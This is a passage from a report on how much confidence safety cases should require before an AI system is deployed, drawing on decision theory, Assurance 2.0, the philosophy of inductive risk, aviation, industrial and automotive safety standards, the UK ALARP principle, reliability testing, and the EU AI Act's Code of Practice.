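At the high end, the doubt column shows more clearly than the confidence column how demanding the rule is. At the low end, a top claim with the seven-day fragment's 22% confidence would make deployment worthwhile only if the loss was less than about 28% of the benefit.

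Barrett and colleagues think a confidence figure may be most useful for less critical systems, because engineers can use it to decide when to stop working. They suggest that for the most critical systems, it may be clear even without a figure that maximum effort is necessary. But somebody still has to decide whether that effort was enough.

### Waiting for better evidence

The rule compares deploying now with never deploying, but a developer can usually also wait. Suppose H is 9B and confidence is 95%. Deploying now is worth 0.95B − 0.45B, or 0.5B, so the rule allows it. But a perfect test of the claim would avoid the expected loss of 0.45B, so waiting for that test is better if the delay causes a loss of less than 0.45B.

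If waiting for a perfect test means a loss of k, deploying before the test makes sense only when (1 − p)H is less than k. When k is a tenth of B, deploying today requires 98.9% confidence, compared with 90% if today were the only chance to deploy.

Real tests are worth less than a perfect one. Suppose a test catches half of the false claims and wrongly fails a tenth of the true ones. Stopping bad deployments saves 0.225B and stopping good ones loses 0.095B, so the test is worth running if the delay loses no more than 0.13B. A test that discriminates as poorly as the shutdown drill, which 99% of compliant companies and 90% of the others would pass, is worth less than 0.04B, so a developer shouldn't hold up a release for it unless the delay would lose even less.

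Waiting can also harm people, for example if the system would have helped doctors catch a disease earlier. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the risks of AI with the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and treats doing nothing as one option among others. It argues that when a choice is unavoidable, decision-makers have to use expert probabilities, even though these are imprecise and contested. The Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either.

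### Harm that is uncertain, unshared or permanent

Nobody knows H exactly, and the rule uses its average, which can be far above its most likely value. Suppose there is a 99% chance that H is 9B and a 1% chance that it is 9,999B. The average is about 109B, so the threshold is 99.1%. An assessor who used the most likely value would set the threshold at 90%. More than nine-tenths of the average comes from the unlikely case, which the experts also know least about.

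A false claim doesn't always lead to disaster, and this lowers the threshold. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 999B, but a false claim would lead to one only one time in ten, and the developer would otherwise get the usual benefit. The required confidence then falls from 99.9% to 99%. The experts therefore have to judge both how likely the claim is to be false and how likely a false claim is to lead to disaster.

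The people who benefit from a deployment may not be the ones it harms. If a developer receives all of the benefit B but would bear only 1% of a loss of 999B, its own threshold is 91%. It could release the system in good faith at 95% confidence, even though counting everyone's gains and losses would require 99.9%. A developer may instead be too cautious if it keeps only a small part of the benefit because most of it goes to users.

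Even in a correct total, other people's savings can outweigh one person's death. Many people would want a limit on the risk to bystanders, however large the benefit. Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of death for any bystander, and each would face a one-in-1,000 chance if the claim were false. The probability that the claim is false then can't exceed 0.1%, whatever the value of B.

Averages are a reasonable guide when gains and losses can balance out over many decisions. They work less well for an irreversible catastrophe, because no later gains follow it. If a developer makes 100 releases with exactly 99.9% confidence in the safety claim for each, and the doubts are independent, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one claim is false. If the public would accept only a 0.1% chance over the whole series, each release needs about 99.999% confidence. A developer that assessed each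 release separately could approve all of them without noticing the combined risk.

The loss also has to include everything that a permanent catastrophe would prevent in the future, so H may be enormous. As H grows without limit, the threshold approaches 100% and nothing could meet it. Philosophers call it "Pascal's mugging" when a tiny probability of a vast harm dominates a decision in this way. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that this objection isn't really relevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

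That answer depends on the claimed probabilities being sound, and someone who invents a disaster can also invent a large probability for it. Assurance 2.0 already applies a better safeguard to defeaters. The person who raises a disaster should likewise give a specific reason to expect it that reviewers can examine, such as a mechanism or a test result.

### When the argument itself is wrong

A safety case may conclude that the chance of a disaster is one in a million. That figure applies only if the argument is right. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this with a formula that they take from a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency:

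R = Pok × Rok + (1 − Pok) × R¬ok.

Pok is confidence that the argument is correct, Rok is the risk if it is, and R¬ok is an estimate of the risk without the argument. Suppose Rok is one in a million, R¬ok is one in 100 and Pok is 99%. Then

R = 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001.

The total risk is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the figure in the safety case. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. Lowering Rok from one in a million to one in a billion would hardly change the total, although it would make the safety case look a thousand times stronger.

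To reduce the total to one in 100,000, the developer could raise Pok to 99.91%. Alternatively, it could leave Pok at 99% and reduce R¬ok to about one in 1,100 with a safeguard that doesn't depend on the argument. For example, suppose the argument is that a model lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Restricting its network access would still help if that argument failed. Adding such a safeguard may well be easier than raising confidence in the argument by 0.91 percentage points.

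Testing and argument can be combined in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby note that early nuclear regulators seemed to presume that a protection system was faulty, and required extensive random testing to show that it would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If the regulators had accepted 90% confidence that the system had no dangerous faults, a much cheaper test for one failure in 100 would have given the same result, since a 0.1 chance of faults times a 0.01 failure rate is 0.001. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this simplifies the full treatment, which has to justify keeping the two judgements separate.

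Physicists faced a similar problem with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a dangerous black hole. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result assumes that the expert's argument is sound. The theory could be wrong, the model could misrepresent the problem, or the arithmetic could contain a mistake. If the chance of such a flaw is much larger than the calculated probability, that probability is suspect. Ord and colleagues conclude that the collider's risks were larger than the official estimates.

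The collider is an extreme case. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds of a black-hole disaster, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰. No human argument is that reliable, and if there were even a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake in the reasoning, Mangano's figure would add almost nothing to the total probability of disaster.

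That doesn't make the risk one in a million, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The total also depends on R¬ok, which may be very low given other evidence. For example, cosmic rays have produced more energetic collisions than the collider's for billions of years without destroying the Earth.

A new AI system has no such record. To estimate R¬ok, experts have to imagine how much harm the system might do if the safety case were worthless. If they can't tell whether R¬ok is one in 100 or one in ten, the total in the first example could be anywhere between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. A decision-maker should see both figures.

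### Should experts weigh the cost of error?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid judging how bad a mistake would be. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, he reasoned, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

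An assessor using Assurance 2.0 makes this kind of decision whenever she treats a leaf claim as true because its evidence has passed the threshold. Whoever chose the threshold judged how bad an error would be, perhaps without realising it.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists can report a probability instead of accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and leave the decision to people who know what is at stake. The same hypothesis may matter to several decisions, so no single threshold for accepting it would suit them all. A 90% probability that a company would remove a system within a day might be enough for a recipe assistant but far too low for a system that could help people make weapons.

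Jeffrey's division of labour helps avoid counting the same harm twice in a safety case. An expert worried about a disaster might report 0.85 out of caution when she believes 0.95, and the decision-maker might then set a high threshold because of the same disaster. Another expert on the panel may not have adjusted her answer at all, and an analyst who averages the two answers can't tell whether either was adjusted.

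Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and so still accepts a hypothesis. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that an expert who states how strongly she believes a claim isn't accepting a second claim about her belief. That seems right about the number itself, but the expert bases her number on evidence that other people have already sorted and labelled.

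The philosopher Heather Douglas developed this point in 2000 with the example of research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists examined slides of rat livers and had to decide whether borderline changes were tumours. Calling too many changes tumours would make the chemical look more dangerous than it was, and calling too few would make it look safer. Anyone who later calculated a probability of cancer from the counts would rely on those decisions.

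People who evaluate AI models face similar choices. Suppose a model produces an attack plan that is half right. If the evaluators count this as a failure, the evidence for an inability claim looks stronger, and an expert who sees only the final score will raise her probability that the claim is true without knowing that the increase came from a scoring choice. The evaluators could count the borderline cases both ways and give the experts both scores. The borderline cases don't matter much if the experts' probabilities barely change between the two scores, but the decision-maker needs to know if they change a lot.

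Later philosophers disagreed about how far careful reporting can solve the problem. Katie Steele argued in 2012 that scientists who advise policymakers have to translate their beliefs into a standard format, such as a fixed set of likelihood terms. When a belief doesn't fit the format exactly, the scientist has to consider which error would be worse. Gregor Betz replied in 2013 that scientists can leave the value judgements to others by making only hedged statements that are beyond reasonable doubt. An expert could follow his advice by giving a range for the removal claim, such as 0.80 to 0.95. That is more honest than a falsely precise 0.90, but if the threshold is 0.90, somebody still has to decide whether the range is good enough.

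For safety cases, Jeffrey's arrangement is the better starting point. Experts should give the probabilities they actually believe, and somebody accountable for the consequences should set the threshold. Douglas's objection is a good reason to record the borderline decisions behind the evidence, but not for experts to adjust their probabilities.

### The thresholds Assurance 2.0 leaves open

Assurance 2.0 needs a threshold in four places, and Bloomfield and Rushby don't set a pass mark for any of them:

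- **Weight of evidence.** An assessor accepts a leaf claim when the evidence supports it strongly enough by a confirmation measure. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest finding a suitable level through numerical experiments.
- **Inductive steps.** These make a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby try to eliminate them above the leaves but tolerate a few when there is no credible alternative, provided that the remaining risk is small. Barrett and colleagues describe the requirement as a predefined threshold of probability or credibility.
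- **Residual doubts.** The chance that the team was wrong to accept a doubt, combined with the worst possible consequence, must fall below a "threshold for concern". A doubt above it is significant, and the developer has to resolve it. A minor doubt falls below it but could exceed it together with others. A negligible doubt stays below it even if there are many like it.
- **The top claim.** Here the threshold balances confidence against the cost of obtaining it. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that people often set this balance informally, if they state it at all.

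These thresholds constrain one another. In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby divide residual doubts into doubts about missing premises, the evidence and the reasoning. They show that the probability of a false top claim can't exceed the sum of the probabilities assigned to these three kinds of doubt. If the top claim needs 99.9% confidence, keeping that sum below 0.1% would guarantee it. A team that sets its evidence threshold out of habit may use up the whole 0.1% on doubts about the evidence before it considers the other two kinds.

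The method leaves the numbers out partly because it is meant for many kinds of system, and the right threshold depends on the harm each could do. For less critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby would relax the requirements on evidence and rigour to save money, but would still insist on sound logic.

They also distrust the absolute confidence values they calculate. Suppose every step in an argument rests on three subclaims and a side-claim, and the claims at the lowest level all have 0.99 confidence. Under the product rule, confidence falls to 0.96 after one level, 0.85 after two, about a half after three and less than 0.08 after four. With a threshold of 0.90, almost any large safety case would fail, including those for aircraft that have since proved very safe. Their newer rules avoid much of this decline.

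Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to leave the final decision to human judgement. In what they call a sentencing statement, the assessors say whether the system is safe enough and why they trust their verdict. Among other things, they state that they understand how critical the decision is, have actively explored doubts, and have identified evidence that could prove them wrong.

A sentencing statement is much more informative than a bare "95%", but the assessor still needs a threshold. If she approves a system whose failure would do 99 times as much harm as its success would do good, she is acting as if she were at least 99% confident that it won't fail. A reviewer can ask whether she is that confident, and she may find this harder to answer than whether the system is "adequately safe".

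### One pass mark or a graded scale

A single pass mark for every system, such as 95%, would let outsiders compare developers and stop a developer from choosing a convenient threshold for its own product, which the H/(H + B) rule makes easy. A developer that puts the loss at nine times the benefit, when it is actually 99 times, lowers its threshold from 99% to 90%. Exaggerating the benefit has the same effect. Both figures are uncertain enough that an optimistic developer could reach the lower threshold honestly.

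A single threshold is far too strict for some systems and far too lenient for others. Suppose the threshold is 95%, and let B be the benefit if the system succeeds. If failure would cost B and confidence is 90%, refusing to deploy gives up an average gain of 0.8B. If failure would cost 999B, approving a system at 95% confidence means accepting an average loss of 49B. Raising the threshold to 99.9% would prevent that loss but would also block most of the harmless products.

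An outside body can avoid this by publishing a scale in advance that requires more confidence for greater harm, much as aviation and car making already grade their assurance work. The developer then can't choose its own threshold, and two developers whose systems could do similar damage face the same requirement. A graded scale keeps the main advantages of a fixed number, provided the outside body decides where each system belongs on it. The body should base that decision on facts that are hard to manipulate, such as the number of users, the results of dangerous-capability tests and how quickly the developer can withdraw the system. It should also assess related releases together, so that a developer can't split one risky deployment into ten that each qualify for a lower band.

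It is less clear whether the scale should account for benefits. The rule includes B, and it seems wrong to hold a cancer-screening system to the same standard as a video game just because they could do equal damage. But developers can easily inflate their forecasts of benefits, and the people at risk may not share in the benefits. The outside body could base the bands on harm alone and grant exceptions when it finds the benefits unusually large and well supported.

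Making confidence figures comparable takes more than a common threshold. If one developer averages its figures and another multiplies them, 95% doesn't mean the same for both. The outside body would also have to specify how to word the top claim, how to question the experts and how to combine their answers. That is much more work than choosing a number, and it would be needed for a fixed pass mark as well as a graded scale.

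### High thresholds and unreliable numbers

The greater the possible harm, the more the decision depends on probabilities close to 1, which people are worst at judging. An expert relying only on past emergencies needs 98 successes in a row to reach a probability of 99%, and 998 to reach 99.9%.

Overconfidence also causes much larger losses when H is large relative to B. Suppose H is 999B and a panel gives its claims 99.9% confidence, the break-even point. If only 99% of those claims are true, each deployment loses 9B on average. Now suppose H is 9B and the panel gives its claims 90% confidence, which is again the break-even point, but only 89.1% are true. The panel is still overconfident by 0.9 percentage points, but the average loss is 0.09B, a hundredth as much.

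In aircraft certification, the required confidence can far exceed what an expert could honestly claim. If a faulty system is certain to fail, meeting the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours would take 99.9999999% confidence that the system has no faults, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "completely implausible".

They suggest asking instead whether an aircraft type will get through its whole working life without a catastrophe. An assessor who is 90% confident that the type has no dangerous faults can give it at least a 90% chance of doing so, however many flights it makes. That is not good enough if regulators approve ten types at this level of confidence, since they should expect one of the ten to be faulty. The extra confidence has to come from experience.

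Bloomfield and Rushby draw on work by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo, who found the most pessimistic assumption about faults that is consistent with the initial confidence. On that assumption, an aircraft type that starts with 90% confidence and completes any large number of flights without a catastrophe has at least a 97% chance of completing the same number again. On the first day, regulators need only enough confidence for the first six months with a small fleet, not for the type's entire working life, and those months provide evidence for the next, larger stage.

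A developer could release an AI system in stages too, but the calculation assumes that future use resembles past use and that each flight is an independent trial. With AI, attackers learn from one another and developers keep changing their models. The method also relies on people reporting failures promptly and correcting them. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Boeing 737 Max crashes as evidence that the method can't work without a genuine safety culture. Gradual experience also doesn't help if the first failure is a permanent catastrophe.

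A limited release lowers the threshold, H/(H + B), only if it cuts the possible harm by a larger proportion than the benefit. If a developer offers a model to 1% of its customers, the benefit may fall to about 1% of what a full release would bring, but one malicious customer could perhaps still do the full amount of damage. The threshold would then be higher than for a full release. Releasing the model only to vetted customers, or removing its most dangerous functions, is more likely to lower the threshold.

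Most biases raise confidence in a safety claim, so a low figure is more trustworthy than a high one. If the possible harm requires 99.9% confidence and a panel gives 95%, the decision not to deploy is easy, since the true figure is probably even lower. If the panel gives 99.95%, the developer still needs a way to limit the damage if the panel is wrong, such as an automatic cut-off.

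## How established industries grade the confidence they require

For decades, regulators and standards bodies in aviation, process control and car making have used scales that grade how often a system may fail, how much statistical evidence has to support that rate, and how much work the developer has to do. The scales don't grade an assessor's confidence in a claim. A scheme can be strict about one of the three requirements and have no rule about another.

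### Aircraft systems and their software

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) bases the tolerable failure rate for large aircraft on the worst effect of a failure. DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software, separately grades the work required of the developer. According to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), the developer must meet from 26 objectives at Level D to 71 at Level A. For some objectives, someone other than the author of the work has to check it.

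| Worst effect of a failure | Highest rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Checked independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
| Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 |
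| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European regulator EASA asks applicants to satisfy every objective for their software's level. A developer who meets only 68 of the 71 objectives for Level A therefore doesn't pass. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software that meets its objectives. Its definition of assurance, reproduced in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), refers to actions that provide "adequate confidence" but doesn't quantify that confidence.

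No measurement links the two scales. From Level B to Level A, the tolerable failure rate falls a hundredfold, while the developer takes on two more objectives and 12 more independent checks. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the safety argument implicit in DO-178C. They report that the committee behind the standard broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed little on why, and even less on why each belonged at a particular level. Holloway and Graydon didn't try to quantify the argument's strength, because they would have had to guess how effective each objective is.

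The billion-hour figure also comes from a rough calculation. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that aircraft systems caused about four accidents in every 10 million flying hours, and the target was to get this below one. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill people, as was assumed, each is allowed a hundredth of that target, or one accident in a billion flying hours. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions and each only just met the limit, the total would be ten times the target.

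The FAA says that a purely quantitative analysis is generally insufficient to show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough, because the analysis is itself uncertain. With very narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is. This rule protects passengers if an expert has been overconfident about one component. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA also accepts graded development work under standards such as DO-178C.

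The FAA also doesn't assign probabilities to crew or maintenance errors, which it considers infeasible to quantify at present. If a warning is recognisable and the response doesn't overload the crew, the analyst may assume that the crew will respond correctly. The removal claim in the cyber example depends on this kind of human response.

Assuming that people will respond correctly to a failure can be worse than estimating the probability that they will. When Boeing assessed the 737 Max, it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation of MCAS, its flight-control software. It therefore rated that failure as less than catastrophic, and the design let the software act on a single sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In 2024 the FAA issued guidance to carry out an instruction from Congress that manufacturers clearly document pilots' response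 times.

The crashes also illustrate a limit of DO-178C that Holloway and Graydon describe. Its objectives cover whether software meets its requirements, while a separate process decides whether those requirements are safe and which level applies. A developer may therefore meet every objective while perfectly implementing bad requirements.

### IEC 61508 and ISO 26262

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as the shutdown system of a chemical plant. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The levels are based on the chance of failing when needed for systems that rarely have to act, and on the number of dangerous failures per hour for systems that act often or continuously.

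| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, published in 2010. Voting on the third closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects it to be published in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition adds requirements on how independent the people who check the work must be.

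Engineers can estimate how often a component wears out, but a design mistake is in every copy from the start. In the draft third edition of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the IEC concedes that the probability of such systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it still lets a developer claim the target rate for a safety function after meeting all the requirements. This convention is useful to buyers and regulators, but it isn't evidence about the rate. In 2007, Bloomfield and colleagues called the inference from meeting the requirements to achieving the rate unvalidated, and suggested discounting it by two bands.

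Nobody has shown that compliance achieves the failure rates required at the highest levels, and showing it would be hard. Checking that SIL 4 software fails less than once in 100 million hours would take hundreds of millions of hours of comparable use. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, manufacturers with many identical units in service could collect enough data if users reported failures.

The draft also limits its scope to AI software that engineers can develop and check by existing methods and, with extra requirements, some software that they can't fully check that way. For a third class, where no adequate methods exist, the draft mentions only the hardware. A large language model would presumably fall into that class. In aviation, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* argues that a machine-learning system can meet the objectives of Level D, which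 is far less demanding than Level A, despite major incompatibilities with traditional development.

Under ISO 26262, the standard for car electronics (current edition 2018), engineers rate a hazard for severity (up to 3), for how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (up to 4) and for how hard it would be for drivers to avoid that harm (up to 3). A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Suppose a car might brake hard without warning on a motorway. A crash could kill, cars spend much of their time on fast roads, and few drivers behind could react, so the hazard rates 3 + 4 + 3 and gets level D. If the fault could only occur while towing, which takes up less than 1% of driving time, the second rating would fall to 2 and the level to B.

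ISO 26262 sets a target for random hardware failures of fewer than one per 100 million hours at level D, and fewer than one per 10 million hours at levels B and C. It sets no target rate for software mistakes, only requirements for how the software is developed.

| Scheme | Tolerable failure rate | Statistical confidence in the rate | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA guidance | By severity | No figure | By severity |
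| DO-178C | None | No figure | 0 to 71 objectives |
| IEC 61508 | By SIL | Over 90% on one hardware route | By SIL |
| ISO 26262 | Hardware, levels B to D | 70% for parts already proven in use | By level |

None of the four sets a minimum for an expert's confidence that the system is safe. IEC 61508 comes closest. On one of its two routes for hardware, designers have to keep improving a system until they are more than 90% confident that it meets its target. Expert judgement may help set the component failure rates. But the 90% covers only random hardware failures, so a developer could meet this requirement and still have serious doubts about the software.

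Bloomfield and Rushby think confidence figures would be useful in graded schemes, where they would show how much confidence a developer loses each time it accepts weaker evidence for a less dangerous item.

### The UK's limits and its cost test

Once a developer meets a failure-rate target, the target gives it no reason to make the system any safer. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 still requires employers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. If they are prosecuted, they must prove that they couldn't reasonably have done more.

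The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, added numerical guidelines in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). They concern a person's chance of being killed in a year:

- Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, the risk is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits.
- Below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable, and the HSE doesn't usually press for more.
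- In between, people may tolerate the risk for the sake of the benefits, but only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

For large accidents, the HSE suggested that one killing 50 or more people should have a chance below 1 in 5,000 a year.

In the middle region, an employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The principle comes from a 1949 court case about a miner's death. Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of being killed by it, which amounts to one expected death over 20 years. A £5 million safeguard that halves the risk would prevent half an expected death, worth £1 million if the authorities value preventing a death at £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the safeguard. But for high risks to the public, the HSE has cited a factor of up to ten between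 cost and benefit. At a factor of ten, the plant should spend up to £10 million, so it has to install the safeguard.

Under a similar duty, a developer that needed 95% confidence and had 96% would still have to add an independent shutdown authority unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This is a good safeguard against wrong estimates, because a cheap precaution is worth taking whether the true figure is 96% or 80%.

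The British limits don't specify how confident an expert must be in the estimated risk. If she is 90% confident that a neighbour's yearly risk is 1 in 100,000 and sees a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit for the public.

### How long a test would have to run

In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London explained why testing can't establish the lowest failure rates on these scales. Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To show with confidence c that the rate is no higher than λ, a test without failures has to last

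t = −ln(1 − c) / λ.

For 95% confidence, that is about 3/λ, and for 99% about 4.6/λ.

| Failure rate to show | Hours without failure, 95% | Hours without failure, 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 (34 years) | 460,000 (53 years) |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million (3,400 years) | 46 million (5,300 years) |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion (342,000 years) | 4.6 billion (525,000 years) |

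Bloomfield and Rushby give 115,000 years for a commercial aircraft, which is about a billion hours and by this formula provides only 63% confidence. Even the weakest rate allowed at SIL 1 takes 34 years to demonstrate with 95% confidence on one copy of a system. If one failure occurs, 95% confidence in the aircraft target takes 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then repair the fault, they have a new program whose record arguably starts at zero.

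Running many copies at once accumulates hours faster, but not fast enough for aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need 1,000 years to complete 3 billion hours. Cars accumulate hours much faster because there are so many of them. ISO 26262 lets a manufacturer reuse a level D part as "proven in use" after about 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident, which gives 70% confidence in a rate below one in a billion per hour. A million cars driven for 300 hours a year each reach that total in four years. The manufacturer has to show that the part and its use haven't changed, and it learns the result only after a million people have driven the cars.

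The 95% in the table is statistical confidence, which means that a system worse than the limit would have failed during the test at least 95% of the time. It isn't the probability that this system meets the limit, which also depends on what the assessor knew beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an assessor who starts with practically no idea of the failure rate should, after t hours without a failure, give the system only an even chance of surviving another t hours. She would have to watch a billion hours without a failure before giving the system an even chance of surviving a billion more.

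They then considered whether other evidence could fill the gap, including mathematical proof, the records of earlier products, and running several separately written versions of a program together. Each can justify some confidence, but they concluded that none could justify the step from what testing can show to a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Separately written versions, for example, would support a claim that strong only if they failed independently, and showing that they do takes about as much testing as the original claim.

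### Adding an expert's prior

An assessor usually knows something before the test. Peter Bishop, Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo and others at City developed conservative Bayesian inference as a way to use that knowledge. The expert states only a belief she can defend, and the analyst assumes the worst about everything she did not state.

Suppose she is 90% confident that an emergency shutdown system has no dangerous faults, and won't guess how bad it would be if it had any. The system then works correctly on 1,000 demands in a row. Let θ be her confidence, n the number of demands and q the unknown chance that a faulty system fails on a demand. The probability of failure on the next demand is

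(1 − θ) q (1 − q)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ].

The analyst looks for the q that makes this largest. If q were one in ten, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed during the 1,000 demands. If it were one in a million, the fault would hardly matter. The worst value is about one in 960. A system with that q has a 35% chance of surviving 1,000 demands, so the expert's doubt falls from 10% to 3.8%. The chance of failure next time is therefore at most 0.038 × 1/960, or about one in 25,000.

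Before the 1,000 demands, the worst-case assumption was that a faulty system always fails, which gave a bound of only one in ten. The next table shows how the result depends on the expert.

| Prior confidence that there are no faults | Bound after 1,000 demands without failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 3,600 |
| 90% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 270,000 |

This is a much better use of an expert than asking her directly for 99.996% confidence that the next demand will succeed, and errors in her answer have a limited effect. If she says 90% when the evidence justifies only 50%, the bound on the probability of failure is seven times too optimistic, which is serious, but the true bound is still about one in 3,600.

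The method can also shorten a test. Suppose the requirement is 95% confidence in a failure rate below one per million hours, which takes 3 million hours of testing without an expert's opinion. If an expert is already 90% confident that the rate is below one per billion hours, the worst-case calculation reduces the testing to about 750,000 hours. If she is only 50% confident, the test still takes 2.95 million hours.

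The bound holds only if the 1,000 demands resembled future ones and were independent of each other, the system stayed the same, and somebody would have noticed a failure. The expert also has to give her 90% before she sees the operating record, or the assessor would count the record twice.

### Seismic studies and the SSHAC levels

American nuclear regulators grade expert judgement by the procedure used to obtain it. A nuclear plant has to withstand earthquake shaking that might occur only once in 10,000 years or even less often. Seismic instruments have existed for little more than a century, so engineers depend on how seismologists interpret the evidence.

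In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each ran a large study of earthquake hazard at plants in the eastern United States. Their average results for the same sites differed widely, partly because one expert's model of ground shaking had raised the Livermore average, much as one extreme answer raised the starfish panel's. In 1997, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) concluded that most of the serious pitfalls in such studies were procedural rather than technical, and it proposed four levels of study.

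| Level | How the study works |
|---|---|
| 1 | A small team reviews the published data and models and makes the judgements |
| 2 | The team also questions outside specialists about their data and models |
| 3 | A larger team holds a series of workshops where specialists present and challenge competing models, and reviewers follow the work from the start |
| 4 | Several experts or teams each build their own assessment, and a facilitator leads the workshops and combines the results |

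The choice of level depends on how uncertain, disputed and complex the question is, how much it affects the hazard, and how concerned the regulator is. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance is to use Level 3 or 4 for new hazard models for nuclear plants. After the Fukushima accident, the commission told every American plant to reassess its earthquake hazard, and the operators of the western plants commissioned Level 3 studies.

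A higher SSHAC level doesn't require the experts to be more certain. Their range may well be wider, because they must represent every technically defensible interpretation, including ones they don't favour. In protocols such as IDEA, each expert gives their own belief instead. SSHAC makes it harder for a confident majority to drop an awkward model, but it gives the team that does the weighing a lot of power, which is why the reviewers attend throughout. It doesn't require seed questions, so it doesn't directly test whether the experts' ranges are too narrow.

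Studies at the higher levels are slow. A Level 3 study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States ran from 2008 to 2011, but many plants could then use the result for years because the geology hardly changes. The evidence behind a claim about an AI model might be out of date before the second workshop of such a study. A safety case could still grade its claims in the same way. A small team could judge most of the leaf claims from the documents, and the developer could reserve the workshops and outside reviewers for the few claims, such as the removal claim, that could reverse the decision to deploy.

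## Deciding to deploy frontier AI systems

Aviation and automotive standards limit how often a system may fail. As of early December 2026, the European Union and California, whose laws cover the largest AI developers, had neither set such a limit for frontier models nor specified how confident a developer must be that a model is safe. Jackson and colleagues point out that both jurisdictions expect developers to assess severe risks but leave the methods largely undefined. Developers therefore choose their own thresholds and mostly express them in words.

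### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice or show compliance in another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The fourth commitment in the code's safety and security section requires a signatory to specify its own criteria for acceptable risk, determine whether the model meets them, and then decide whether to proceed (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

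The detailed measures limit this freedom a little. They single out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each one, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier its model hasn't reached, and explain why those tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin for abilities the tests missed, improvements made after testing, and safeguards users get around. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead.

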